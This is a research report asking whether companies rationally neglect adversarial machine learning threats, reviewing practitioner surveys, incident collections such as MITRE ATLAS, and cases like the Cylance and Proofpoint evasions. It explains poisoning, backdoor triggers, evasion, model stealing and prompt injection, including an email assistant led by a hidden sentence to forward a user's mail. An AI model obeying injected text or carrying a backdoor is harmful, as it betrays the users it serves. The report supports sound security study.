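# Is industry's neglect of adversarial machine learning threats rational?

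## What are these attacks, and what would make neglecting them rational?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer gives an algorithm many messages labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers fit the labels. Such software breaks in ways that other software does not, because someone who can alter the training data can change what the model learns, and someone who can study the model's answers can look for inputs on which it fails.

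Researchers had found ways past learned spam filters by 2004. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and mid-2024. Documented incidents are scarce by comparison. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They also reviewed surveys of practitioners from 2020 to 2022 and found that most still gave such threats low priority. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still describes a large academic literature beside "relatively few documented operational incidents". Companies may spend little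 on these threats because attacks are rare, but attacks may also look rare because companies that spend little can't detect them.

### The attacks

Poisoning means tampering with training data or labels so that the trained model fails or misbehaves. For example, if a mail provider's filter learns from the "not spam" button, a spammer can open many accounts and press that button on his own messages to train the next version of the filter to let them through. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives the example of a trigger as simple as a white square in the corner of an image. A door camera with that backdoor would turn strangers away unless they held up a card with the white square. Ordinary testing would miss the fault because none of the test photographs contains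 the square.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input so that the trained model gives the wrong output. For example, a fraudster might blur the bank's logo on a fake login page so that an image-based filter no longer recognises it. Laboratory attacks make subtler changes. In the best-known demonstration, a change too faint for a person to see led a model to label a panda as a gibbon. Formally, if a model f gives an input x its correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that gets a wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, and stays within a small distance ε of the original, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A common way to find x′ is to compute a gradient, which gives the direction of change for every pixel that raises the model's error fastest, and to alter the pixels in that direction. An attack that an algorithm computes this way, against the target model or a copy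 of it, is called an optimised attack.

Other attacks extract information from the model. Model inversion recovers information about the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. With a face-recognition model, an attacker can repeatedly adjust a picture, keeping each change that raises the model's confidence that it shows a particular person, until the picture resembles that person. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where the presence of someone's record is enough to reveal private financial history.

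Model stealing means copying a model's abilities without permission, usually by training another model on its answers. For example, a firm might send many sentences to a translation service and train its own translator on the replies. Developers routinely use the same technique, called distillation, to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, so it is an attack only when done without permission.

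Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because an application combines its developer's instructions and outside content into a single stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as when a customer tries to get at the hidden instructions of a shop's chatbot. In an indirect injection, the text is in content the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email assistant that opens a message, follows a sentence inside it, and forwards the user's mail to an outsider. This can happen when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox.

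### What the attacker can see

How difficult these attacks are depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, architecture (the layout of the network) and parameters. Researchers favour this assumption because it tests a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can still optimise an attack by estimating the gradient from repeated queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the result will work on the target too.

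Many real attackers have less than black-box access, because the model is part of a larger system that also includes input preprocessing, fixed rules, other models, usage limits and human reviewers. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people subject to it cannot tell whether, when or why it acted. A shopper whose card payment fails does not know whether a fraud model, a fixed rule or a clerk stopped it, so the shopper learns almost nothing from the failure.

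The model and the system around it can also fail separately. In one experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, researchers subverted the processing of an image before it reached the model. The model correctly labelled the image it received, but that image was no longer the one that had been submitted. In the opposite case, researchers built a copy of the model in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint and used it to evade the original. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that other parts of the detection system were not attacked and kept working. A threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, will therefore misstate the danger if it covers only the machine learning model.

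### What counts as an attack

In 2016 Twitter users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, into producing racist tweets. Raff and colleagues mention the episode but do not count it as adversarial in the machine learning sense, because people did it by hand, and they exclude from their list all cases that relied on human effort alone. Vassilev and colleagues include some manual methods. Among real-world evasion attacks they list more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool ID.me, an American identity-checking service, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of somebody else. They also list a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service. Pustozerova and colleagues borrow an international security standard's definition, which does not depend on the method used: an attack is any attempt to destroy, expose,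 alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or use of it.

"Attack" can mean only optimised attacks, or it can mean any deliberate subversion of a model, including hand-made tricks. Whether the neglect is rational depends partly on which meaning one picks. There are few cases in the narrow sense, and the matching defence, a robust model trained or built to keep giving correct outputs under attack, is expensive, so skipping it is easy to justify. The broad sense covers many more cases, and a good part of the remedy is ordinary measures, such as a second identity check, a limit on automated accounts and a person who looks at the doubtful ones, so a company that skips them is harder to excuse.

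The narrow meaning is also hard to apply. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and concluded that the attackers had used simple tricks. They admitted that they could not be certain, since either an algorithm or a guess could produce the same blurred logo. Language models add to the difficulty, because a prompt injection can be a sentence that anyone could type, and a count restricted to optimised attacks would miss it. The broad meaning seems better for judging a company's decisions, because a fraud costs the victim the same whether the thief used an optimised attack or a simple disguise. The narrow meaning suits one decision, which is whether to pay for a robust model.

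### Neglect, considered and unexamined

A company may spend nothing on defence because it has assessed the risk and accepted it, or because it has never thought about the risk. In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, publicly explained why evasion by optimised inputs was not his main worry. He argued that criminals can easily compute such an input, but that it is hard to engineer a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Many attacks that were more common already got past detection, so he saw no reason to put this one first. One may disagree, but he considered the risk before accepting it. By contrast, some developers told interviewers in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models.

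Surveys seldom distinguish companies that weighed the risks and chose not to act from those that never considered them. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British study, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any practice or process for managing the security risks. A third had no plans for one, according to the law-firm site Alston Privacy, which could include both kinds of company. Most seem more likely never to have considered the risks, since only 30% of all businesses had carried out any cyber security risk assessment.

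A business that neglects these threats without assessing them may still be right by luck. Its neglect can even be reasonable, because assessment also costs money. Among businesses in the DSIT survey that had suffered a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. A small shop with one purchased chatbot could decide from these figures that studying its exposure is not worth a consultant's fee. This argument weakens as the model is given more tasks, and the survey is poor at capturing rare, very expensive incidents.

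### Rational for whom?

In this report, a choice is rational if it minimises the sum of expected loss and the cost of defence, given the information available. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost. For example, a hypothetical company that faces a 1% chance per year of an attack costing it £200,000 has an expected loss of £2,000 a year, so a defence that costs £10,000 a year is a bad purchase even if it works perfectly.

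This test applies to a company's decision to skip a defence, given what its managers knew or could easily have found out, regardless of whether an attack followed. The test is hard to apply because nobody knows how likely an attack is. According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), even the number of organisations vulnerable to poisoning is unknown. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because they say it depends too much on the application.

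If the same attack also costs the company's customers £2 million, the combined expected loss is £22,000 a year, and the £10,000 defence is worth buying. But the company's own expected loss is still £2,000, so it still declines. This choice is rational for the company even though it is bad for society, and better information would not change it. Only something that makes the company bear its customers' losses would, such as liability, a contract or a regulation.

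### Three answers

Raff and colleagues hold that the neglect is mostly sound prioritisation. Robust models take far more computing to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so they burden a company every day, whether or not it is attacked. They think most companies face a low probability of an optimised attack, because an adversary with the necessary knowledge usually has an easier way to do the same harm. They instead recommend controls around the model: restricting who can query it, auditing a sample of its predictions, and signing training data so that tampering can be detected. They make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models many customers build on, and they want robustness on every company's long-term plan. Their argument therefore excuses a company for neglecting robust models only if it secures its systems in other ways.

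On a less flattering view, companies neglect these attacks because they lack knowledge and have weak incentives to defend against them. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and reported that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks or respond to them. We cannot say that people in that position have weighed the risk. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who reported prior knowledge of the subject were more concerned about individual attacks. Low concern may therefore reflect ignorance, though the correlation could also arise because worried people study the subject or because specialists in any danger tend to rate it highly. The argument from incentives requires only that much of the loss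 falls on people other than the company that chose not to defend its systems, and that those people cannot easily check its defences. Just 15% of businesses in the DSIT survey reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

Pustozerova and colleagues come close to arguing that neglect was rational for older systems but is not for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take many steps and use tools to reach a goal. They accept that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and that nobody has yet used optimised attacks on a large scale. But they want companies to defend in advance, because the impact could be high and agents may raise it further. A spam filter that fails lets through a bad email, whereas an agent that follows the instructions in that email may run code or send out files. A larger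 loss per attack is not enough to make neglect irrational, because the expected loss is still small if the probability of an attack is small enough. The case for defending is much stronger if the probability has also risen, and it might have, because writing a sentence that misleads an agent takes far less skill than computing a gradient.

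## What do companies know and do about the threat?

Most of the evidence on why companies leave their models undefended comes from five studies that appeared between 2020 and 2023. The firms they describe worked mainly with classifiers and forecasting models, so the studies are now dated. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range of companies but contain much less about motives, so the older studies are still the best source on that question.

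### What companies say and what they staff

Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, set out to interview two people at each of their 28 organisations: the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security. All 28 organisations said that the security of AI systems was important to their business. Only six were ready to assign anyone to it, and those six were all large organisations or government bodies. Five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 were not securing their machine learning systems and said they lacked the tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, which does not fit its own table.)

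The figure of six is a better guide to companies' priorities than what they tell interviewers, because hiring staff costs money and saying that security matters does not. But it does not prove negligence. The analyst's ranking has held up fairly well. In the DSIT survey, with fieldwork in late 2025, 38% of British businesses had experienced phishing in the previous year, and 69% of the businesses and charities with any breach or attack named phishing as the most disruptive kind. A company that can afford one more security specialist would probably do well to have them work on phishing first. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of phishing, because staff can learn to recognise a phishing email but few companies would recognise a poisoned model.

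Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, found a similar gap within individuals. They ran an online survey from July to October 2020 and had 83 complete responses after excluding students. Of these practitioners, 65% said securing their models was important or very important. Yet 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks on the questionnaire, even with a short explanation of each. The researchers also scored each person's awareness, based on familiarity with attacks and defences. This score had almost no relationship with how important the person said security was (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers told respondents at the start that the survey was about security and privacy awareness, so some of the 65% may have given the answer that seemed expected.

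In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) took more care to hide the subject from recruits by not mentioning security in the advertisement. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place.

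How damning that last result is depends on what the models were for. One participant forecast distribution and finances for a postal service, and another made macroeconomic predictions for a government finance department. It is hard to see who would attack the first or how an outsider would reach the second. A missing defence is a fault only where an attacker can reach the model and gain by fooling it. The interviews covered barriers to defence, not whether each system needed defending.

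### The reasons people give

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 practitioners how likely an attack on their own AI systems was within the next 12 months. Only 17.2% rated the likelihood high or very high, and 49.6% rated it low or very low. The researchers then described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked why it was or was not relevant to them. The table lists the three most common reasons for dismissing each attack and the number of replies that gave each reason.

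| Attack | Most common reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders have no access to the data (14); not relevant in this use case (9); doubts about the attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Outsiders have no access to the data (11); not relevant in this use case (10); doubts about the attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Not relevant in this use case (10); the data are not sensitive (9); no argument given (4) |
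| Model stealing | Not relevant in this use case (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7); hard to do (4) |

Most of these reasons belong in a threat model. One participant's training data came from clinical studies that the company ran itself. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worth little. Grosse and colleagues also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. A few participants were very concerned about it, but overall they rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that they were reading the descriptions and thinking about them.

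The title of the Boenisch survey can mislead here. It comes from a written comment by one participant, who went on to say that the systems were for research rather than production. Someone who has never thought about securing a research prototype has not obviously neglected anything.

Even a relevant reason for dismissing a threat can be false, and none of these researchers could inspect the systems to check. Five of the replies that dismissed evasion argued that the training data was protected, but evasion doesn't alter training data. The most common reply on evasion was that nobody outside can reach the data. That is true of a sensor inside a locked factory, but not of any service where customers send in their own pictures or text, because there the attacker supplies the input.

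Doubts about the attacker are the weakest of the common reasons for neglecting the threat. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, and seven of them doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One who worked in medicine could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the model, though a clinic that is paid by diagnosis might gain from it. Another participant, whose company let the public upload images, admitted that some users might try to get around the system. He was not worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it so far. That inference is fair only if the company looks for poisoning, and none of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed reported monitoring a model for such attacks.

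Companies' actions provide better evidence of considered judgement. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven measures each organisation had in place, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had more of them if the respondent had already seen someone get around an AI system (p = 0.012), rated a future attack as likely (p = 0.013), or worked somewhere with more mature AI projects (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real relationship, so these results are fairly convincing. Company size made no significant difference. Overall, the findings are roughly what one would expect if companies spend in proportion to the danger they face.

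The same finding would appear if causation ran the other way, because a company with good logs and an incident team will notice intrusions that another company misses, and so report more exposure. The measures on the list are also general, and few of the incidents that respondents described were clearly attacks on machine learning. So the finding shows that companies that have or notice more incidents take more care in general, but it provides little evidence about whether they have weighed attacks on machine learning in particular.

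### What practitioners get wrong

Among the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, the 40 with prior knowledge of the field worried more about individual attacks than the other 99 and had significantly more protective measures in place. Their general level of concern was no higher, so knowledge seems to change how people judge particular attacks more than their overall sense of danger. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that specialists are just more anxious.

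In interviews by Mink and colleagues, some practitioners underestimated the risk because they didn't know how attacks work. One worked for a contractor that offered its models to customers over a public interface. He thought evasion was possible only for someone who had broken deep into the company's servers, but a black-box attack through the public interface would be enough. A data science manager in banking felt protected because the security team was the first line of defence. But clients could query the models as part of the normal service, and a security team has no reason to stop a client from doing what the contract allows.

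Bieringer and colleagues heard the same confusion at the start-ups they studied. One participant began to reason about evasion but ended up talking about access keys. Another thought that membership inference would require logging in to the company's computer. Both were thinking about how to prevent unauthorized access, but the attacker may be a customer who already has legitimate access.

Mistakes like this make it hard to distinguish considered neglect from unexamined neglect. The contractor's employee had thought about evasion and had a reason for not worrying, so on a questionnaire he would count as someone who had assessed the risk and found it low. But his judgement was wrong, and researchers cannot distinguish it from a sound one if their survey records only the conclusion.

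Companies can also be protected without knowing it. In the start-up interviews, nine of 15 participants believed they had something in place that worked as a defence. Several companies had people check the data or the outputs, or retrained their models on cases where the model's confidence was low, purely to improve quality. These practices can make an attack harder. Bieringer and colleagues did not test how much they help, so this is weak evidence of protection, but a count of deliberate defences will understate how protected companies are.

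Practitioners know so little about adversarial machine learning because nobody asks them to learn about it. Mink and colleagues call this the first of three groups of barriers. Participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included the subject. Company security training dealt with passwords and phishing. The three people who had encountered it in university courses could each name a threat to a real system, but none could describe a concrete defence. Only one participant had to consider adversarial attacks as part of an assigned task. He worked on military intelligence and guessed that one practitioner in ten could read the academic papers.

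### Nobody's job

The second group of barriers concerns assessment. Engineers tested their models thoroughly for accuracy and odd inputs, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could break his model. Only one of the 21 participants had deliberately tested a model against adversarial attacks. The third group concerns the organisation, where participants described two different problems.

At some companies, nobody was responsible for protecting the models. When asked who protected them, people named the security team, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. Four of the 15 start-up participants likewise passed the responsibility to clients or other teams. Boenisch and colleagues found someone in charge of model security in most cases, but they also found companies, small and large, where nobody was.

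The other was that defence competes with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant said his projects ran on such short schedules that he had no time or energy for it. The military contractor thought a proper defence would take three or four very expensive people and cost millions of dollars a year. A participant who dealt with a bank said it would not accept a less accurate model for the sake of defence, because lower accuracy would lose it money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

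Deadlines, salaries and lost accuracy are organisational pressures, but they are also what a rational company should weigh against its expected loss from attacks. A manager who turns down a team costing millions because the model brings in less than that has made a sound decision, whether or not he can explain evasion. The problem is more that no one in these accounts knows enough to weigh both sides. The data scientists know what the model does but little about attacks. The security team knows about attacks but, in several of these companies, never works with the data scientists. Clients and managers set the requirements, but several participants doubted that either group had heard of the problem. When no one is responsible for assessing the risk, the company has not meaningfully accepted it, because no one was in a position to do so.

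### Trust in suppliers

Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, only two built their machine learning systems from scratch. Sixteen used ready-made software frameworks, and ten bought machine learning as a service. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already hardened against adversarial attacks. They were used to conventional software, where a library from a large company has usually been tested thoroughly. One organisation said it expected its service provider to supply robust algorithms. In the Boenisch survey, a practitioner who trained models and stored data with cloud companies hoped that the default security would be enough.

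Leaving security to the provider is a good habit for ordinary software. A small firm that runs its own mail server is usually worse off than one that rents, because the provider has better staff and spreads their cost over many customers. Providers can also help against some attacks on models by limiting queries, controlling access to stored data and watching for odd patterns across all their customers. But the argument fails for attacks that depend on how the customer uses the model. A framework will train a model on poisoned data just as it would on clean data, and its makers cannot know that a particular shop retrains its model every night on whatever visitors type.

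A company's trust in its supplier also counts as judgement only if the company has done some checking. Few British businesses review their immediate suppliers' cyber risks, though 48% of large businesses do, compared with 12% of those in the smallest category. A large company that trusts its supplier may well have checked, but a corner shop almost certainly hasn't and probably couldn't interpret the answer if it did.

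Language models have deepened this dependence. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in fields from healthcare to law. Most worked on products such as question-answering and dialogue systems, writing prompts for existing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and fitting them into applications without altering them. Such a team cannot retrain the model to resist attacks, so it must rely on the supplier to secure the model, and it must secure the rest of the application itself. It is unclear whether these teams understand that division of responsibility. The interviews covered how they judge the quality of their products, and there seems to be no comparable study of how they deal with attackers.

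The closest evidence comes from people who use language models rather than build them. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), researchers talked to staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders, about using language models in their work. The participants first named the challenges they saw. The researchers then introduced five risks specific to language models, including leaks of sensitive data, because they thought security experts might not have them in mind. This precaution does not measure what the participants knew, but it is notable that the researchers thought it worth taking even with security professionals in 2026.

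### Have companies changed since?

The most encouraging recent figure is from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once. DSIT's figure for British businesses with an interest in AI is far lower, at 24%.

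The two surveys differ mainly in their respondents. The Forum's include employers with more than 100,000 staff, while DSIT's sample represents British businesses as a whole, most of which are tiny. DSIT's 24% is also a share of a group that includes firms still only considering AI, which have little to manage yet. *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025 2026*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, reports that almost half of businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them. So it seems likely that large organisations now commonly check AI tools before using them, and that small ones mostly don't.

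A company's process for assessing an AI tool might include a serious attempt to subvert it, or might only be a form on which the vendor states where it stores data. The Forum's respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI (34%), followed by attackers' growing capabilities (29%). A company with those concerns will sensibly ask what its staff paste into a chatbot, but may never ask whether a stranger's document could contain instructions that the chatbot would follow. The rise from 37% to 64% is therefore good evidence that companies now pay attention to AI security, but weak evidence that they pay attention to adversarial machine learning.

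Research on attitudes has not kept up. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with an education in security (p = 0.017) or work experience in it (p = 0.035) were more concerned about the attacks. The links with an education in machine learning (p = 0.101) and work experience in it (p = 0.056) were not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers call this an "expertise effect". With 12 people, though, one changed answer could move a result across the threshold, and running six such tests raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. The result agrees with Grosse and colleagues' finding on knowledge but adds very little evidence for it.

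The academic half of the study consists of 15 students, who tried two security puzzles and answered a different set of questions, so it does not allow a direct comparison with the professionals. It does contain one useful detail. Nearly all the students had played capture-the-flag games, in which people learn security by breaking into practice systems. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way and nine about cryptography, but only one about adversarial machine learning. (Kakkad and colleagues also describe the Boenisch study as interviews with 72 people. The original was the online survey of 83.)

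### How much of the neglect is judgement?

All of these samples are small and mostly self-selected, but this matters less because the likely biases mostly run in one direction. They tend to bring in people who know and care more than average, so the true level of awareness at the time was probably lower than reported. Kumar and colleagues drew 22 of their 28 organisations from security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link to the Boenisch survey, 94 finished it, unpaid and after reading that the subject was security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities, including one for users of a toolbox for defending models. Nine people who looked at their questionnaire declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them, and up to 35 of the 139 who answered were pure academics.

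The study that hid its subject from participants fits this pattern, since it also found the most ignorance, although its questions were different. It has the opposite weakness, because freelancers who see only part of a company may not know what its security team does. Mink and colleagues themselves found that teams rarely talked to each other, so some of the defences that participants lacked may have existed elsewhere in the company.

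The best objection to reading the interviews as evidence of ignorance is that engineers may not know what their company has decided. A head of security may have examined the threat and decided to leave it, as Konstantin Berlin did at Sophos, without telling the people who train the models. In that case, it would not be alarming that an engineer had never heard of poisoning. The objection probably applies to some large firms. But Kumar and colleagues also spoke to the security side, and found analysts who assumed the frameworks were safe and mostly could not have detected an attack. If those organisations had made a considered decision to neglect the threat, it is unclear who made it.

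No study asked companies whether they had compared the cost of a defence with the loss it would prevent, so we don't know how much of the neglect each cause explains. The evidence suggests that considered judgement explains a minority of it. The clearest examples are in the replies that Grosse and colleagues collected, in which dozens of people gave specific and often plausible reasons for dismissing an attack. More often, at least up to 2023, no one at the company seems to have considered whether a defence was worthwhile, though they might have found a decent reason for doing nothing if they had.

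A company that decided it needs no defenses and one that never considered the question both spend nothing, and both may be right. The difference hardly matters for a single year's budget, but it does when circumstances change. "No outsider can reach our data" was a good answer for a model that learned from a company's own clinical studies, but it stops being true if the company later adds an assistant that reads incoming email. A company that had deliberately relied on that answer then has a reason to look again, while one that never asked may not notice that anything relevant has changed.

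## Which poisoning and evasion attacks have been documented?

Many practitioners dismissed poisoning and evasion because they doubted that anyone would bother to attack them. Recorded cases can test whether they were right. Several organisations collect these cases, but they count different things, and researchers rather than criminals produced many of the best-known entries.

### What the collections count

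MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, is the collection closest to the subject. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it and illustrates the methods with case studies. Release notes from MITRE (2021) list 13 case studies at the launch in June of that year. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 for September 2025, and *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, gives 57 for the May 2026 release. ATLAS gained 20 case studies between June 2021 and September 2025, and another 24 in the following eight months.

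More people were looking for attacks, and on more kinds of system, so the growth in ATLAS case studies does not show a surge in attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which 16 companies helped to add more than 20 case studies. MITRE also made it easier to submit cases, moved to monthly releases and extended its coverage of language models and agents.

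One ATLAS case study describes a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses. The team queried an internal model that allotted cloud computing resources until it could build a working copy. It then found inputs that the copy got wrong and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. CyberDefenders opens its guide with this exercise and later describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", which is only loosely true, since this one involved no criminal.

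MITRE grades the evidence for attack methods rather than for individual cases. A method is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades don't distinguish malicious attacks from exercises among the 57 case studies in ATLAS, so the exact number of malicious cases is unclear, but it is below 57 and possibly far below.

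The AI Incident Database is much larger and much less specific. It covers AI failures of every kind, including unfair decisions that involve no attacker, so its size is almost no guide to how many attacks there have been. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents from it up to December 2024, which journalists, users and researchers had submitted. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections and, in a July 2026 update, listed this one as having more than 1,500 entries. The 1,600 items it held in 2022 were reports, and several reports can describe one incident.

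Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, assembled a smaller collection of 32 security incidents, some from earlier reports and some they gathered themselves. Their sources are anonymous, which lets victims describe things they would not say publicly but makes the accounts hard to check. They found that many incidents happened because ordinary good practice in security and privacy was not followed, which is a reason not to treat all 32 as attacks on models.

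The comparison by Bieringer and colleagues also includes Huntr, a platform with more than 2,300 entries, where registered users submit security flaws that others can reproduce. A flaw is not yet an incident. On the definition these researchers propose, an AI security incident must compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and must also lead to harm, such as damage to property or a breach of people's rights. By that standard many famous "attacks" on machine learning are only vulnerabilities. (Their comparison gives ATLAS 31 case studies, which must be out of date, since MITRE itself listed 33 ten months earlier.)

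### Six objections

Raff and colleagues tried to establish how many supposedly real-world cases deserve the name. They started from the ATLAS case studies, dropped those with no other detailed source, and dropped those that relied on human effort alone, which removed Tay. They then added some prominent papers that presented their attacks as practical. This left eight cases, which they checked against six objections. In short form these are:

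- Easier route: the attacker could reach the same goal in a simpler way.
- No gain: the attack would not get a real attacker what he wants.
- Ordinary fix: measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- Laboratory only: researchers ran the attack on curated data, without the rest of the system around the model.
- No malice: academics ran it under realistic conditions, or even against a live product, but it is unclear who else would want to.
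- Disclosed flaw: an outsider found the weakness and told the company, which acted on it. A criminal would have had the means and a motive, but nobody may have confirmed that one used it.

Two of the eight cases concern copying, of a translation model and of search results. The table shows the other six.

| Case | Who acted | Objections | Reported loss | Optimised attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Outsider who disclosed the flaw | Disclosed flaw | None | No |
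| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsider who disclosed the flaw | No gain; disclosed flaw | None | Apparently, on a copy |
| Face check at a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Ordinary fix | About $77 million | No |
| Hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | Easier route; no gain; laboratory only | None | Yes |
| Sound that fools a voice check | Academics | No gain; ordinary fix; laboratory only | None | Yes |
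| Exposed data of a face-recognition service | Outsider who disclosed the flaw | Disclosed flaw | None | No attack reported |

The eight cases consist of three academic demonstrations, three flaws that outsiders disclosed, one fraud, and one commercial dispute, in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results. The list is small and hand-picked, so it can't be taken to represent all of ATLAS. But it came from a deliberate search for real attacks, and that search found only one clear crime, the fraud.

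The objections support different conclusions. "Laboratory only", "no malice" and "disclosed flaw" are reasons to doubt that a real attack has happened, while "easier route" and "no gain" are reasons to doubt that one will. "Ordinary fix" is not a reason to doubt either, because an attack that an ordinary fix would have prevented still does the same harm. Raff and colleagues include this objection because they want to know whether a company needs a robust model, and it is a good objection for that purpose. But it has no bearing on whether companies can safely ignore evasion, and it is the only objection they raise to the $77 million fraud.

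### Evasion

Cylance, an antivirus company, used a machine learning model to detect malware and a whitelist to prevent false alarms. Someone outside the company reverse-engineered the whitelist from the product and inserted pieces of it into malicious files, which the detector then accepted as harmless. This took skill, but Raff and colleagues describe no optimisation in the attack. They call it a rediscovery of the "good word" attack that researchers described in 2005, in which a spammer gets past a filter by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail.

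Raff and colleagues generally oppose using robust models, but they think robust machine learning was one of the only viable options for Cylance. An antivirus company sells its product to home users, so anyone can buy a copy and study it indefinitely, and the company can't limit their queries or check who they are. This access made the robust model necessary, so defenders can't always reserve robust models for optimised attacks and rely on ordinary controls against hand-made ones.

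The Proofpoint case is closer to the attacks studied in the academic literature. Proofpoint's filter left traces of its scoring in the emails it handled, and the outsiders used these to train a copy of the filter, which helped them evade the original. The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. Raff and colleagues rate the danger as low because the rest of the system kept working, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own response, and the company has an incentive to say so. The other parts also might not have stopped the message, even though nobody attacked them.

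Another reason for calm is that attacks designed with imperfect knowledge of the target model often fail. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for an attacker who knew everything about the model. That is a serious handicap for many purposes, but it would be much less of one for a spammer, who can send a million messages and still benefit if only a third arrive.

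The academic demonstrations have more obvious weaknesses. In one, a printed sticker on a hat stopped a system from recognising the wearer's face, but the effect dropped sharply on other recognition models. Raff and colleagues add that anyone who sees such a sticker will know the wearer has something to hide. Their objection is fair for a guarded entrance but weak for an unattended camera. In the other demonstration, a sound played during speech made a voice check accept the wrong person, but the attack seems to have required a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone.

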